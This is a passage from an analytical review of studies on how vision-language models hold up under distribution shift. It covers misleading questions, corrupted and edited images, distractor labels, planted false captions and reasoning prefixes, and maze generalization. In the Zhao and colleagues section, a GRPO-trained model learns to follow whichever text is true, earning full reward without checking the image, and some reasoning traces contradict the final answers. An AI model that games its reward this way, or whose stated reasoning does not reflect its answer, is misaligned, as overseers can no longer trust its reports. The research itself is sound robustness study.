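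- Level 3 pairs an unusual image with a question that states what would normally be true.

At each level, half the questions are multiple-choice and half ask for a short answer in the model's own words. Wang, He and colleagues sort the responses into correct answers, answers that match the false suggestion or expectation (the trap), and other errors. They then calculate a Visual Robustness Score:

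VRS = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

Here A is the share of correct answers and R, called resistance, is one minus the share of trap answers. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gives the trap answer to 20 and gives other wrong answers to the remaining 10. Then A is 0.70, R is 0.80 and the VRS is 0.75. If all 30 errors were trap answers, the VRS would be 0.70. The score can't be lower than accuracy, because every correct answer also avoids the trap. Despite its name, the VRS describes performance in one condition and does not compare ordinary with shifted data.

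The average VRS of Qwen2.5-VL rose with model size, from 0.71 with 7 billion parameters to 0.75 with 32 billion and 0.79 with 72 billion. Wang, He and colleagues argue that size does little to overcome text bias, because VRS rises much more slowly than accuracy. But in their results both rose by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, with average accuracy going from 65.7% to 73.5%.

Switching from the Instruct to the Thinking version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lowered the VRS from 0.75 to 0.72 and average accuracy from 68.7% to 66.0%. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that the model uses its trace to argue for its expectations or for the user's false claim. False claims do not seem to be the main problem, because the Thinking version was 3.6 points behind at level 1, where the question is neutral, and 3.5 points behind at level 2, but only 0.7 points behind at level 3, where the question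 is misleading. From level 1 to level 3, the Thinking version lost 4.6 points and the Instruct version lost 7.5, so the Thinking version was no more vulnerable to the misleading question.

Several features of the experiment could explain the lower accuracy. The two versions have separate weights. The prompts asked for a direct choice or a brief phrase, which suits an Instruct model better. All models ran at temperature 0, so they always chose the most likely next token, but the recommended temperature for Qwen3-VL's thinking mode is 1.0. The experiment also has no level that combines an ordinary image with a neutral question, so it lacks a clean baseline for measuring how much accuracy drops on unusual images.

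Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) included such a baseline in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They used an image generator to change one property of a familiar scene, producing, for example, a three-legged peacock or a diamond-shaped stop sign. They made the ordinary images with the same generator, so a difference in accuracy between the two sets could not come from the style of generated pictures. Two people checked every image. The final set has 650 ordinary and 510 edited images, with questions about colour, shape, direction, number of legs and spatial relations.

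Even a fairly large model lost a lot of accuracy on the edited images. Without a reasoning trace, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL correctly answered 83.2% of questions about the relative positions of two objects in ordinary images and 41.2% in edited ones.

Wang, Wu and colleagues then tested thinking in a small and a large model from each of two families and found that, if anything, it helped the smaller models more. Qwen3-VL's Thinking version did about as well as its Instruct version at both 4 and 32 billion parameters. In Gemma 4, thinking helped the small E4B model but did not consistently help the 31-billion-parameter model.

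This result is weaker evidence about robustness than the dataset could provide, because Wang, Wu and colleagues report only overall accuracy curves for thinking and do not separate ordinary from edited images. Thinking could have raised accuracy on edited images and lowered it on ordinary ones, and the overall curves would not show it.

The token limit may also have hidden a benefit of thinking. Wang, Wu and colleagues gave thinking models 1,024 tokens for the trace and answer together, and counted a response as wrong if it had no answer in curly brackets. The small Qwen3.5 models in Tan and colleagues' tests used far more tokens. Those questions were probably harder, but some traces in the newer test may still have been cut off before the answer. If both modes scored 70% and one thinking response in ten was cut off this way, thinking could have scored anywhere from 70% to 80% with more tokens.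 Wang, Wu and colleagues do not say how often this happened.

### Tasks that thinking wins

Thinking mode does much better when the model has to work out a rule. *VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) has four-option visual puzzles built from photographs, at three levels. At level 1, the model picks the patch that fills a hole in a picture, or identifies a street scene that is 50% or 80% covered. At level 2, it sees a three-by-three grid of photographs with one missing and must find a rule for colour, number or orientation. At level 3, several of these properties vary at once.

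Malagurski Törtei and colleagues compared thinking with direct answering in MiMo-VL and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, and high with low reasoning effort in GPT-5. They describe the benefit as consistent across all models and levels, though more reasoning scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was MiMo-VL at level 3, where both modes scored about 25%, no better than guessing. In a more detailed breakdown, GPT-5 also scored lower at level 1 with high effort (31.1%) than with low effort (31.4%).

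The largest gains came at level 2, where thinking raised Qwen3-VL's score from 24.1% to 37.2% at 4 billion parameters and from 28.3% to 46.8% at 30 billion. The larger model also gained more at the other two levels. Here size did affect the benefit of thinking, though the 30-billion-parameter model is an imperfect example of a large model because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

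Gains from thinking depended on whether the model could recognise the relevant property. In puzzles where all pictures in a row share a colour, thinking raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 26.2% to 88.0%. In the equivalent orientation puzzles, thinking lowered its score from 26.8% to 23.0%. Orientation is hard for these models even outside puzzles. When naming one property of a single picture, GPT-5 got 97.6% right for colour and 49.6% for orientation. This fits the two-factor illustration, in which better inference helps little if the model misreads the fact it needs.

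Malagurski Törtei and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens and counted a response as wrong if it looped or never reached an answer. These failures lowered the thinking scores, so they do not explain why thinking mode scored higher. For Qwen3-VL, the difference could still be due to separate weights, since its non-thinking scores come from the Instruct versions.

GPT-5 scored 49.8% at level 2 and 34.4% at level 3 with high reasoning effort, compared with 47.0% and 32.9% with low effort. Low effort still includes some reasoning, so the full effect of thinking may be larger. But replacing the pictures with written descriptions helped far more, raising GPT-5 to 85.0% at level 2 and 66.0% at level 3. Most of its errors therefore seem to come from reading the pictures. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer frontier models may benefit differently from extra effort.

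The effect of thinking also varied by task on questions about 3D objects built from coloured blocks. Across 12 open-weight models, thinking raised accuracy by 13.9 points on counting an object's different colours and by 13.8 points on judging whether the object would fit in a container, but lowered it on counting the total number of blocks. When asked for the number of blocks of every colour, the models scored 0.7% without thinking and 1.0% with it, while people scored 93.3%. The thinking condition also used prompts that broke each task into steps, which may explain some of the gains. All the objects came from one generator, so this tests difficulty rather than distribution shift.

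### The modes side by side

Arrows in the table show the change from the first condition to the second. The scores from Anvekar and colleagues are averages across the image-matching task and the grid game, and those from Wang, He and colleagues are averages across multiple-choice and open questions. All percentages are rounded.

| Study | Shift or other change | Model and size | Direct score | Thinking score |
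|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvekar and colleagues | Unaltered → stylised images | InternVL3.5, 8B | 40% → 29% | 12% → 16% |
| Anvekar and colleagues | Unaltered → stylised images | InternVL3.5, 14B | 58% → 36% | 47% → 39% |
| Wang, He and colleagues | Unusual images, neutral → misleading question | Qwen3-VL, 8B | 75% → 68% | 72% → 67% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Ordinary and edited images combined | Qwen3-VL, 4B and 32B | About 67% and 70% | About the same as direct |
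| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Ordinary and edited images combined | Gemma 4, E4B and 31B | About 59% and 75% | Higher for E4B, no consistent gain for 31B |
| Malagurski Törtei and colleagues | Scene 50% → 80% covered | Qwen3-VL, 4B | 23% → 22% | 38% → 26% |
| Malagurski Törtei and colleagues | Scene 50% → 80% covered | Qwen3-VL, 30B | 26% → 27% | 47% → 36% |
| Malagurski Törtei and colleagues | Scene 50% → 80% covered | GPT-5, low and high effort | 42% → 32% (low) | 43% → 31% (high) |

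(B stands for billion parameters. E4B is the name of a small Gemma 4 model.)

Only the tests with stylised faces and words measure both modes on the same material before and after a clear shift in the images. The tests with covered scenes are similar, but even the easier version hides half the picture. Wang, He and colleagues change the question between levels 1 and 3, but the images are unusual at every level. The edited animals and signs are a real shift, but the published thinking results do not isolate its effect. The patch puzzles in *VisRes Bench* include blurred, brightened and rotated versions, but Qwen3-VL scores close to 25% even on the unaltered pictures, so its score has little room to fall.

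In every row with an arrow, the mode that starts with the higher score loses more points. Direct answering loses more on stylised images and misleading questions, and thinking loses more on covered scenes. This is partly because a higher score can fall further before it reaches chance, which is 25% on a four-option test. A model at 47% can fall 22 points before reaching that level, while a model at 26% can fall only one. The raw drop therefore cannot show that one mode is more robust than the other.

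One way to allow for guessing is to ask how much of a model's lead over chance survives. With four options, the share is

K = (acc₂ − 25) / (acc₁ − 25)

where acc₁ is the percentage correct before the shift and acc₂ the percentage after it. In the grid game with faces, the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 fell from 98.5% to 47.1% when answering directly, which gives a K of 30%. When thinking, it fell from 89.3% to 51.2%, for a K of 41%. Both modes started well above chance, so this is the best evidence in these studies that thinking can make a model more robust. It is also a single task with a single model.

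On covered scenes, the larger model did better as measured by K. With thinking, K was 49% for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 7% for the 4-billion-parameter model when coverage rose from 50% to 80%. K isn't meaningful for direct answering, which was already at chance at 50% coverage for both sizes. ΔB was about −11 points for the small model and −12 for the large one, because only thinking started above chance and had room to fall.

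These results do not support a general rule that thinking harms small models and helps large ones. The apparent pattern in InternVL3.5, between 8 and 14 billion parameters, depends on the smaller model, which often failed to give a usable answer. Thinking helped both sizes of Qwen3-VL on visual puzzles but made little difference to either size's overall accuracy on the combined set of ordinary and edited images. In Gemma 4, only the smaller model gained from thinking.

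### What size buys

Larger models usually score higher on shifted images, but there is little evidence that their scores drop less. In the grid game with faces, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.8% on unaltered images and 29.8% on stylised ones, a drop of 35 points. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 98.3% and 48.4%, a drop of 50 points. Relative robustness barely changed, from 46% to 49%. K rose from 12% to 32%, so by that measure the larger model kept more of its ability.

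Gemma 3 shows no such improvement. Its K was 19% at 4 billion parameters, 25% at 12 billion and 14% at 27 billion, and the 27-billion model was less accurate than the 12-billion model in both conditions. People's accuracy fell only from 100% to 87.6% on the same task.

The best evidence that size reduces losses comes from the multiple-choice questions in *V-FAT*. When a misleading question replaced a neutral one, Qwen2.5-VL lost 5.3 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.7 points at 32 billion, but gained 2.0 points at 72 billion. On open questions, the three models lost 9.3, 11.6 and 10.3 points respectively, so size did not reduce the loss. Large models may be better at noticing the correct answer in a list of options, but no less likely than smaller ones to accept a false claim when they have to write the answer themselves.

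Larger models also gain more from examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues put 16 images with correct answers into the prompt, half of them edited where possible. This raised accuracy on edited images by 15.1 points for Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters and 27.2 points with 235 billion. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The gains were smaller at 4 and 8 billion. Without examples, the large models had often answered from expectation even though they could detect the edited property.

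The same sensitivity can hurt performance when the examples are misleading. On simple pictures, 32 examples with randomly shuffled answers lowered the 235-billion-parameter model's score from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2-billion-parameter model's score stayed at about 63.5%. Reasoning traces, whether good or bad, might likewise affect a large model more, but this experiment did not test them.

Increasing model size helps least on tasks where the main difficulty is perception. In thinking mode, going from 4 to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen3-VL's score from 37.2% to 47.3% on the level 2 rule puzzles in *VisRes Bench*, but only from 28.2% to 30.6% on level 1, which mainly tests perception. People averaged about 90% on level 1. Training on the level 1 puzzles helped much more. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on 100,000 images for each kind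 of level 1 puzzle, which raised its average from 24.5% to 43.7%. That is well above GPT-5's 31% to 33%, although after this training the puzzles were no longer unfamiliar to the smaller model.

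## Degraded images and images with distracting content

An image can become harder to use even when it shows nothing unusual. Fog, blur or noise can hide the evidence needed to answer a question. In the two-factor illustration, this lowers the chance of reading the fact, and reasoning can do little about that. A distractor, such as an irrelevant label on a diagram, leaves the fact readable, but the model may use the label instead. A model that reasons at length has more chances to pick up the distractor, but also more chances to notice that it is irrelevant.

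Sun and colleagues tested both changes on the same six pairs of models, each with a base model and a reasoning model. Five pairs share the base model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they compared with five reasoning models built from it (R1-OneVision, MM-Eureka, MMR1, Vision-R1 and OpenVLThinker). The sixth pairs the Instruct version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with its Thinking version.

### Corrupted images

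For the first test, Sun and colleagues applied 20 kinds of corruption to eight benchmarks with about 15,000 questions in total. These include several types of noise and blur, low contrast, JPEG compression, and weather effects such as fog and snow. One replaces the picture with a blank image, which tests how well a model guesses from the question alone.

Reasoning models behaved much like their base models on corrupted images. Sun and colleagues took the questions that both models in a pair had answered correctly on clean images, and checked which answers were still correct after corruption. On average, the two models were either both right or both wrong on 91.1% of these questions. Some of this agreement is expected by chance. If each model independently kept 85% of its correct answers, the two would agree 74.5% of the time. The rest is probably because the two models share the same visual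 processing, and because some images are hard for any model once corrupted.

On average, the base models' retention was 1.9 points higher than the reasoning models'. Much of this difference comes from R1-OneVision, which was 5.8 points behind its base model. The other gaps ranged from −0.6 to 2.7 points. Qwen3-VL's gap of 2.7 points (90% confidence interval 2.2 to 3.2) is small but probably real.

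On the six general benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-Thinking was more accurate than the Instruct version on corrupted images (66.1% against 63.9%), even though its relative robustness was lower (83.4% against 86.3%). On clean images it scored 79.9% against 74.9%, so corruption reduced its lead from 5.0 points to 2.2.

The separate benchmarks show where that lead comes from:

| Benchmark | Instruct, clean → corrupted | Thinking, clean → corrupted | Lead of Thinking |
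|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 79.9% → 54.0% | 86.6% → 54.3% | 6.7 → 0.3 |
| InfographicVQA (infographics) | 83.0% → 70.3% | 87.4% → 71.7% | 4.3 → 1.4 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 92.3% → 76.1% | 88.5% → 71.0% | −3.8 → −5.2 |
| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 73.4% → 69.5% | 73.1% → 68.2% | −0.3 → −1.3 |
| MMStar (mixed visual questions) | 64.1% → 57.9% | 73.5% → 64.3% | 9.3 → 6.4 |
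| MMMU (university-level exams) | 56.6% → 55.4% | 70.7% → 67.0% | 14.1 → 11.6 |

The Thinking version lost ground to the Instruct version on all six benchmarks. Its remaining lead on corrupted images depends almost entirely on MMMU. Without MMMU, the averages are 65.9% for Thinking and 65.6% for Instruct. Image quality also matters least on that benchmark, where corruption lowered Instruct's score by only about 1 point. On charts, where the model has to read exact values, Thinking's lead of almost 7 points nearly disappeared.

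In mathematics, one of the older models, Vision-R1, kept more of its advantage from reasoning when images were corrupted. It led its base model by 12.9 points on clean images and by 11.6 points on corrupted ones.

### The most damaging corruptions

An average over 20 corruptions hides large differences between them. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models from four families on 49 kinds of alteration, most at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. It used samples from MMBench, which depends heavily on the image, and MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with ten options per question.

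Most settings lowered scores only slightly, but a few had a large effect. On MMBench, the most harmful was strong upsampling, which recomputes the pixels at a different resolution and lowered the models' scores by 26 to 34 points. Strong elastic warping, which bends the image as if it were printed on rubber, lowered them by 23 to 29 points.

How bad an image looks to a person is a poor predictor of how much it lowers a model's accuracy. Glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average at its weakest setting. The strongest darkening lowered it by only 1.6 points, and the strongest JPEG compression lowered it by less than 1 point for the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that scrambling or warping changes the pattern within each patch that the vision encoder processes, while darkening leaves it mostly intact, but they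 did not test this.

Two simple changes also lowered MMBench scores by a surprising amount. Turning the image upside down reduced them by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours reduced them by 10.1. However, these changes can alter the correct answer. For example, inverting the colours turns a white car black, but Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be accurate descriptions of the altered image.

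A drop in accuracy also means more on a test that a model can't pass without looking. Saxena and colleagues therefore ran every model with no image and calculated a relative corruption error:

RCE = (acc_clean − acc_corrupted) / (acc_clean − acc_no image)

An RCE of 100% means that the corrupted image is no more useful than no image. The measure resembles 1 − K from the previous section, but uses accuracy without the image instead of chance accuracy. Suppose a model scores 90% with clean images, 78% with corrupted ones and 42% without any. Corruption removes 12 of the 48 points that clean images add, so the RCE is 25%.

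This helps explain the weak and inconsistent effect of model size. On MMMU-Pro, corruption lowered the scores of larger Qwen3-VL models more. Multiplying their published average RCE by the value of the image gives mean drops of about −0.5, 0.5 and 2.1 points for models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. But the larger models also gained more from the image (17.0 points at 30 billion parameters, compared with 7.1 at 4 billion). The smallest model hardly used the image, so corrupting it could do little to lower the score.

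On MMBench, having the image raised accuracy by about 48 points for all three models, and their mean drops were 1.9, 2.5 and 1.7 points, with no trend. Differences between model families were larger. The share of settings that reduced a model's clean accuracy by more than a tenth was 4% to 5% for the Qwen3-VL models and 8% to 10% for InternVL3.5. These results cover direct answering by models of up to 30 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest models.

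Saxena and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL with a step-by-step prompt and in its Thinking version. The scores below for corrupted images are averages over all 133 settings, calculated from the published drops in score.

| Benchmark and size | Direct, clean → corrupted | Step-by-step prompt, clean → corrupted | Thinking, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, 4B | 88.4% → 86.5% | 86.9% → 84.4% | 89.3% → 87.5% |
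| MMBench, 8B | 90.2% → 87.7% | 89.6% → 86.4% | 91.1% → 88.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, 4B | 31.5% → 32.0% | 32.1% → 30.8% | 43.5% → 41.0% |
| MMMU-Pro, 8B | 35.2% → 34.7% | 42.0% → 38.9% | 50.0% → 46.2% |

The pattern matches the results of Sun and colleagues. The Thinking versions scored highest on corrupted images in every row, but on MMMU-Pro their scores also dropped more than those of direct answering. On MMBench, the step-by-step prompt scored lower than direct answering even on clean images, and corruption widened the gap.

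On MMMU-Pro, the Thinking versions lost their lead under upsampling, the corruption that hurt them most. With strong upsampling, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 26.9% when thinking and 26.3% when answering directly. With medium upsampling, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.4% when thinking and 26.3% when answering directly. These scores are close to the roughly 24% that direct answering achieved at both sizes with no image. Reasoning can't recover what a picture contained once the picture is nearly useless. It also didn't help the models guess better from the question, although a model that keeps trying to read an unreadable diagram might do worse than one given no diagram.

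### Reasoning with cropped patches

Some models reason by editing the image as well as by writing. In visual chain of thought (visual CoT), a model first predicts a box around the region that matters for the question. The system then crops that region, and the model answers from the crop and the full image. In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and VisCoT, with and without the cropping step. They used four datasets (bird photographs, receipts, documents and photographs containing text) and 12 alterations, of which eight were natural corruptions and four were deliberate pixel attacks.

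Cropping gave higher accuracy on altered images in 79 of 96 comparisons, but a larger relative drop in 70 of them. The average relative drop was 26.3% with cropping and 18.6% without.

These averages are unreliable because some of the starting scores are very low. Without cropping, LLaVA-1.5 answered only 9% of the receipt questions correctly on clean images. Elastic warping raised this to 17%, presumably by luck, which counts as a relative drop of −89%. The published figures are also inconsistent. With cropping, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on receipts fell from 33% to 30% under zoom blur, a relative drop of 9%, but the table of drops lists 91%.

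Averaging the accuracies themselves avoids the problem of small denominators. Over the eight natural corruptions, accuracy fell from 33.9% to 32.3% without cropping and from 49.6% to 41.7% with it. These results support the paper's title. Cropping improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, but its advantage shrank from almost 16 points to about 9. Part of the difference between the two drops is a floor effect, since a model that reads almost no receipts correctly can't lose much accuracy.

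Xu and colleagues identify the cropped patch as the weak point. When corruption made the predicted boxes less accurate, the answers also tended to get worse, though stronger corruption could have caused both. When they corrupted the crop as well as the full image, accuracy fell further in all 64 comparisons with natural corruptions, by about 5 points on average. This confirms that the models rely on the crop, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from a blurry crop and how much from a crop of the wrong region.

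As a remedy, they also gave the model crops of regions that a separate object detector, Grounding DINO, had matched to the question. Accuracy on altered images rose by about 6% on average, and often by more than 10% on documents. The extra crops can include the relevant region when the model's own box misses it. They also show the model more detail, which could help on clean images too.

Both models are weak by current standards, and cropping an image is a different kind of intermediate step from writing a sentence. Still, as with Qwen3-VL, the extra step raised accuracy on corrupted images, but by less than on clean ones.

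### Irrelevant content in a clear image

For the second test, Sun and colleagues built Distract-Bench, a set of 506 images with added distractors. They began with 800 questions from MathVision, MathVista and MMMU. Annotators edited 100 of the images by hand. Each distractor had to be true, obvious in meaning and irrelevant to the question, so that the correct answer stayed the same, but it could suggest a particular wrong answer.

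The language model GPT-5.5 then wrote editing instructions for the remaining images, using three of the human examples as a guide each time. An image generator carried out the instructions, and people checked every result and removed the images that broke a rule.

One example in the instructions for GPT-5.5 has three touching circles with radii of 3, 2 and 1. The task is to find the area of the triangle that joins their centres. Its sides are 5, 4 and 3, so it is right-angled and its area is 6. The distractor is a red label that marks an angle of 30° inside the largest circle, between two lines that do not point to the other centres. The label is correct but irrelevant to the task, and a model that mistakes it for an angle of the triangle will calculate ½ × 5 × 4 × sin 30° and answer 5.

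All the models did worse with distractors, and the reasoning models lost more than their base models:

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with distractor | Relative robustness | Right answers that mention the distractor | Wrong answers that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0% | 73.7% | 92.1% | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| MMR1 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 90.3% | 27.3% | 44.0% |
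| MM-Eureka | 81.6% | 71.9% | 88.1% | 16.8% | 35.2% |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1% | 66.0% | 85.6% | 12.0% | 32.6% |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9% | 61.3% | 85.2% | 16.1% | 39.3% |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2% | 69.4% | 84.4% | 21.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct (base) | 84.8% | 83.6% | 98.6% | 35.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 95.3% | 32.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 90.2% | 13.5% | 43.8% |
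| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 95.6% | 9.1% | 53.4% |

The results with distractors are worse for reasoning than those with corruption, because distractors also change the ranking by accuracy. OpenVLThinker was 2.2 points ahead of its base model on clean images but 4.3 points behind with distractors. Of the six reasoning models paired with a base model, only MMR1 stayed ahead of its base when distractors were present.

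Reasoning models' lower robustness on Distract-Bench depends on the kind of change made to the images, not only on the choice of questions. Sun and colleagues tested this by also corrupting the original versions of the same 506 images. On average, the reasoning models' relative robustness was 1.3 points higher than the base models' under corruption, but 5.0 points lower with distractors.

The evidence is weaker for Sun and colleagues' further claim that distraction produces a sharply different pattern of errors. On these 506 questions, a base model and its reasoning version agreed on nearly the same share of items under corruption (84.5%) and with distractors (82.3%). For Qwen3-VL, the gap in relative robustness was also similar, at 2.0 points under corruption and 3.3 points with distractors.

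The differences amount to only a few questions. Qwen3-VL-Thinking's accuracy with distractors was 2.6 points below that of the Instruct version, or about 13 questions out of 506. All six pairs differ in the same direction, but five of them use the same Qwen2.5-VL scores. If that model scored well by chance on the images with distractors, all five comparisons would be biased against reasoning.

GPT-5 is a reasoning model, yet it kept more of its accuracy than GPT-4o, which does not write a separate reasoning trace before answering. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that reasoning helped GPT-5. But the low robustness of the Qwen2.5-VL variants may be due as much to how their developers trained them as to reasoning itself.

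The distractors are also harder to ignore than ordinary clutter. GPT-5.5 was instructed to make each addition look relevant, place it near a related part of the figure and use bright red by default. A student might reasonably assume that a red angle label on an exam diagram mattered. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model rejects plausible but useless hints. A reasoning model may do worse at this because it puts more effort into using all the information provided, which is often a good strategy on mathematics problems.

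### Distractors in right and wrong answers

Sun and colleagues then checked whether each response mentioned the distractor. Every model mentioned it more often in wrong answers than in right ones. For Qwen3-VL-Thinking, the shares were 67.7% and 32.2%. They conclude that models use distractors as evidence in their reasoning, which leads to wrong answers. This surely happens in some cases, and their examples include a trace in which the model copies an irrelevant angle into its answer, but the percentages alone do not show how often it happens.

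Many of the wrong answers may have nothing to do with the distractor. Qwen3-VL-Thinking got 15% of these questions wrong on the clean images and 19% wrong with distractors. If it missed the same questions both times, almost four-fifths of its wrong answers with distractors would have been wrong without them. Hard questions also tend to produce longer responses, and a longer response is more likely to mention any given part of the picture. A model might mention the label only to dismiss it and then make an unrelated mistake in arithmetic. Conversely, a distractor could influence an answer without being mentioned in the response.

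Another of their measures is the harmful reference rate, the share of all responses that both mention the distractor and are wrong. It was higher for every reasoning model than for its base. But the measure rises automatically when a model makes more mistakes, because

harmful reference rate = (share of answers that are wrong) × (share of wrong answers that mention the distractor)

Vision-R1 answered 34.0% of questions incorrectly, and 32.6% of those wrong answers mentioned the distractor, so 11.1% of all its answers were wrong and mentioned the distractor. For its base model, the corresponding figures are 26.3%, 33.8% and 8.9%. Vision-R1 has the higher overall rate only because it was wrong more often, since its wrong answers mentioned the distractor slightly less often.

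A more direct test would use only questions that a model answers correctly on the clean image, and count how often the model switches to the answer the distractor suggests. GPT-5.5's instructions required it to name the suggested answer for each edit, so this information should exist. *V-FAT* used this kind of count for its misleading questions.

### Misleading captions and planted reasoning

The distractors in Distract-Bench are true, whereas *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added false statements to the text. It tested five reasoning models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with RL, in some cases after SFT. The questions, from five test datasets, were simple ones about counting, position and distance.

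The researchers misled the models in two ways. In one condition, they added a false caption to the question, such as one saying that the picture shows five chairs when it shows a different number. In the other, they wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning trace, including the same false claim, and let the model continue.

They also tested whether the models needed a reasoning trace for these questions by replacing it with a short sentence that contained no reasoning. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and test set, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. Only two changes were larger than 2.5 points, and both were improvements. On simple questions like these, reasoning therefore brought almost no average benefit to offset any harm.

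False text lowered accuracy substantially, though much less in some models than in others. In Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, planted reasoning reduced the probability of the correct option to nearly zero. Adding doubt restored much of the lost accuracy, whether the planted reasoning ended with "But I think" or the caption came with a warning that it might be wrong.

The models may have recovered without going back to the image. Zhao and colleagues also tried correct captions and correct planted reasoning, which raised accuracy, and adding the same words of doubt lowered it again. The models seem to respond to how confident the text sounds, whether or not it is true. If a question has two options and the text states the wrong one, a model that treats "but" as a sign to reject the stated answer will choose the right one without looking at the image.

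When Zhao and colleagues added the option "I'm not sure", the models chose it in at most about 12% of cases on average, and accuracy mostly went down. Having to choose an answer therefore doesn't fully explain the models' failures.

They then had a second language model judge whether the conclusion of each trace matched the final answer, regardless of whether either was correct. Three different judge models agreed with one another on 89% to 94% of cases, so the measure seems fairly reliable. It doesn't establish whether the trace describes how the tested model reached its answer.

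Many correct answers given after planted reasoning contradicted the reasoning trace. The *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* gives an example from a question about the number of curtains in a room. The trace contains a long argument that there is one curtain, but the model then picks the correct option, two.

The models that best withstood false text were also the least consistent, even with ordinary prompts. Their answers survived bad reasoning partly because they did not depend on it. Another measurement supports this. Zhao and colleagues used the probability of the correct option under an ordinary prompt to predict which answers would survive planted reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the prediction scored 0.945 for SpaceR, one of the more robust models, and 0.637 for Vision-R1. SpaceR's answers seem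 to depend mainly on its interpretation of the image and question, and Vision-R1's on the text it continues. SpaceR's robustness is therefore not evidence that written reasoning protects an answer.

The closed models that Zhao and colleagues tested (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) lost less accuracy than open models and gave answers that matched their reasoning traces more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust. The models often noticed that a caption conflicted with the picture but did not always resolve the conflict correctly. In one case, a model decided that a cooler must be the "bucket" in the caption.

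The comparison with open models is not exact, however. Outsiders can't write the beginning of a closed model's trace, so Zhao and colleagues put the false reasoning in the prompt and told the model to start from it. A model may reject a user's claim more readily than a thought that appears to be its own. They also left out responses in which a closed model refused or gave no answer.

To see how these weaknesses develop, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on spatial and counting questions. As training went on, accuracy rose even with misleading text, but the reasoning traces matched the answers less often. This might be expected, since the reward depended almost entirely on the final answer.

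In some training runs, 40% of the spatial and counting questions came with an added caption or the beginning of a reasoning trace. Half of these additions were true and half were false, because with only false ones the model could have learned to reject every caption without looking at the image. After this training, accuracy with false captions was close to its ordinary level. The training helped less against planted reasoning, perhaps because a model learns to continue its own trace but can ignore a caption.

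Traces and answers still became less consistent with each other. Rewarding the model only when its answer was correct and matched its trace kept them consistent. But when this reward was combined with the added captions and reasoning, the model learned to follow whichever text happened to be true, which earned the full reward without checking the image. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, sometimes more than between choices of training data.

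## Mazes larger than those seen in training

Mazes let researchers avoid much of the uncertainty about training data. They can fine-tune a model on small mazes only, test it on larger ones, and know exactly how the two sets differ. A program can write correct reasoning traces and check every answer. Since a larger maze is only a covariate shift, a model that has learned the rule for a legal path should lose little accuracy on it.

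### One map in several formats

Neuhaus, Flammarion and colleagues (2026), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, used a simple game called FrozenLake. A player must reach a treasure on a square map without stepping into a hole, and the model answers with a list of moves. In this small example, P is the player, G the treasure (the goal) and X a hole:

```
. G .
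. X .
. P X
```

The solution is left, up, up, right. The researchers gave the model each map as an image or in one of several text formats, and used a program to write the traces. The traces for this map look roughly like this, with coordinates giving the row and then the column, counted from zero at the top left.

| Trace format | Trace for the example |
|---|---|
| None | The answer only: left, up, up, right |
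| Description | The goal is up, but there is a hole, so go left. The goal is up and right, so go up. The goal is up and right, but there is a hole on the right, so go up. The goal is right, so go right. |
| Grid | `. G . / . X . / P . X`, then `. G . / P X . / . . X`, then `P G . / . X . / . . X`, then `. P . / . X . / . . X` |
| Table | The same four maps, with labelled rows and columns |
| Coordinates | Player at (2,0), then (1,0), (0,0) and (0,1), each time with the goal (0,1) and the holes (1,1) and (2,2) |
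| A* search | From (2,1), right and up are holes and down is off the map, so put (2,0) on the list of cells to explore. Take (2,0) from the list and check its neighbours. Continue to (0,1), then follow the path back. |

A* is a standard search algorithm that next explores the cell with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. Some traces combine two formats. For example, in a "coordinates + description" trace, a sentence describing the next move comes before each new set of coordinates.

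Neuhaus and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 1,000 maps, from 3×3 to 6×6, varying only the input and trace formats. They then tested the copies on 200 new maps of each size from 7×7 to 10×10. A program played out every answer, and any route that reached the treasure safely counted as correct.

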